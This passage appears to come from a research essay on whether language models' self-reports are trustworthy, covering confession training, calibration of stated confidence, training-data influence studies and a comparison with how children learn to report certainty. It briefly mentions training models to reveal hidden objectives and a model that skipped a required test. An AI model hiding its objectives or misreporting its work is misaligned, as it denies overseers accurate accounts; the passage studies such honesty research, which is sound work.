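Training can also change what a model is learning to report. Gemma's trivia accuracy fell in the second attempt too. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training changed the behaviour they were predicting, and the gains did not transfer broadly. Anyone who checks a trained model's reports therefore has to measure its state again after training.

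### Confessing an error

Other researchers train models to admit what they have done. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a method for teaching models to report hidden objectives, although the training examples are about ordinary facts. In one example, the user asks for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease. The model wrongly answers "Apoptosis", and the user asks whether it was telling the truth. The model learns to say that it was not. In a matching example, it gives the right answer, "Necrosis", and learns to say that it was telling the truth.

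The researchers chose school-level questions that the model could answer, so it could recognise the false answer by working out the right one and comparing the two. If a model has stored the wrong date for a bridge, the same check will only confirm the mistake. This kind of training can teach a model to admit when its answer differs from what it represents as true, but not to find its confident errors.

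For the same reason, learning to confess misconduct does not necessarily make a model better at admitting factual mistakes. A model that skipped a required test can find the omission in the record of its own work, but that record doesn't show whether a date it gave is wrong. A confession can also be ambiguous. If a model sincerely gave the wrong date and then says "I was not telling the truth", the confession is true if it means that the answer was false, but not if it means that the model lied.

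### Whether people's reports are any different

Some evidence about imitation comes from the training text. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied models whose training data is public. For each response, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence figure and the figure given. They estimated each text's influence by comparing the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters with the direction in which training on the response would move them.

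In OLMo2-13B, the texts about confidence usually had more influence than those about the question and answer, which won only 0.78 comparisons for each one they lost. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the texts about the question and answer won 1.42 for each loss. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be mimicking the language of certainty. However, the ratios hardly changed when the researchers left the stated confidence figure out of the calculation. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the method explains little about why a model writes "90%" rather than "60%".

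Even an honest model would have to learn what "confidence" means from texts about confidence, and people learn the word from other people. A child hears adults say "I'm sure", starts saying it herself, and is sometimes told, "You weren't sure, you were guessing." Wilfrid Sellars built a theory of self-knowledge on this kind of learning in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He imagined people who first learn to explain each other's behaviour by attributing thoughts, and then learn to report their own thoughts because others approve of the reports that fit their behaviour. Eventually they can make such reports without observing their own behaviour. If people learn roughly this way, a report can be honest even though the speaker learned to make it by imitation and correction.

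The comparison with correcting a child favours some kinds of training over others. An adult relies on signs of the child's doubt, such as hesitation or a quick look at the answer page, and can object to "I'm sure" even when the answer is right. A calibration reward compares the model's stated confidence only with whether its answers are correct. Metacognitive feedback is closer to the human case because it also compares that confidence with the model's behaviour over repeated attempts.

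People's reports also change when their knowledge does. A child who reads the bridge's opening date on a plaque stops saying that she isn't sure, without being taught to update her report. Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence by altering its internal activity, but they had not trained it to report its confidence more accurately. The main results for calibration rewards and metacognitive feedback include no comparable intervention. Researchers could add one by teaching a few new facts to a model trained with either method, without mentioning confidence, and checking whether its stated confidence rises only on those facts.
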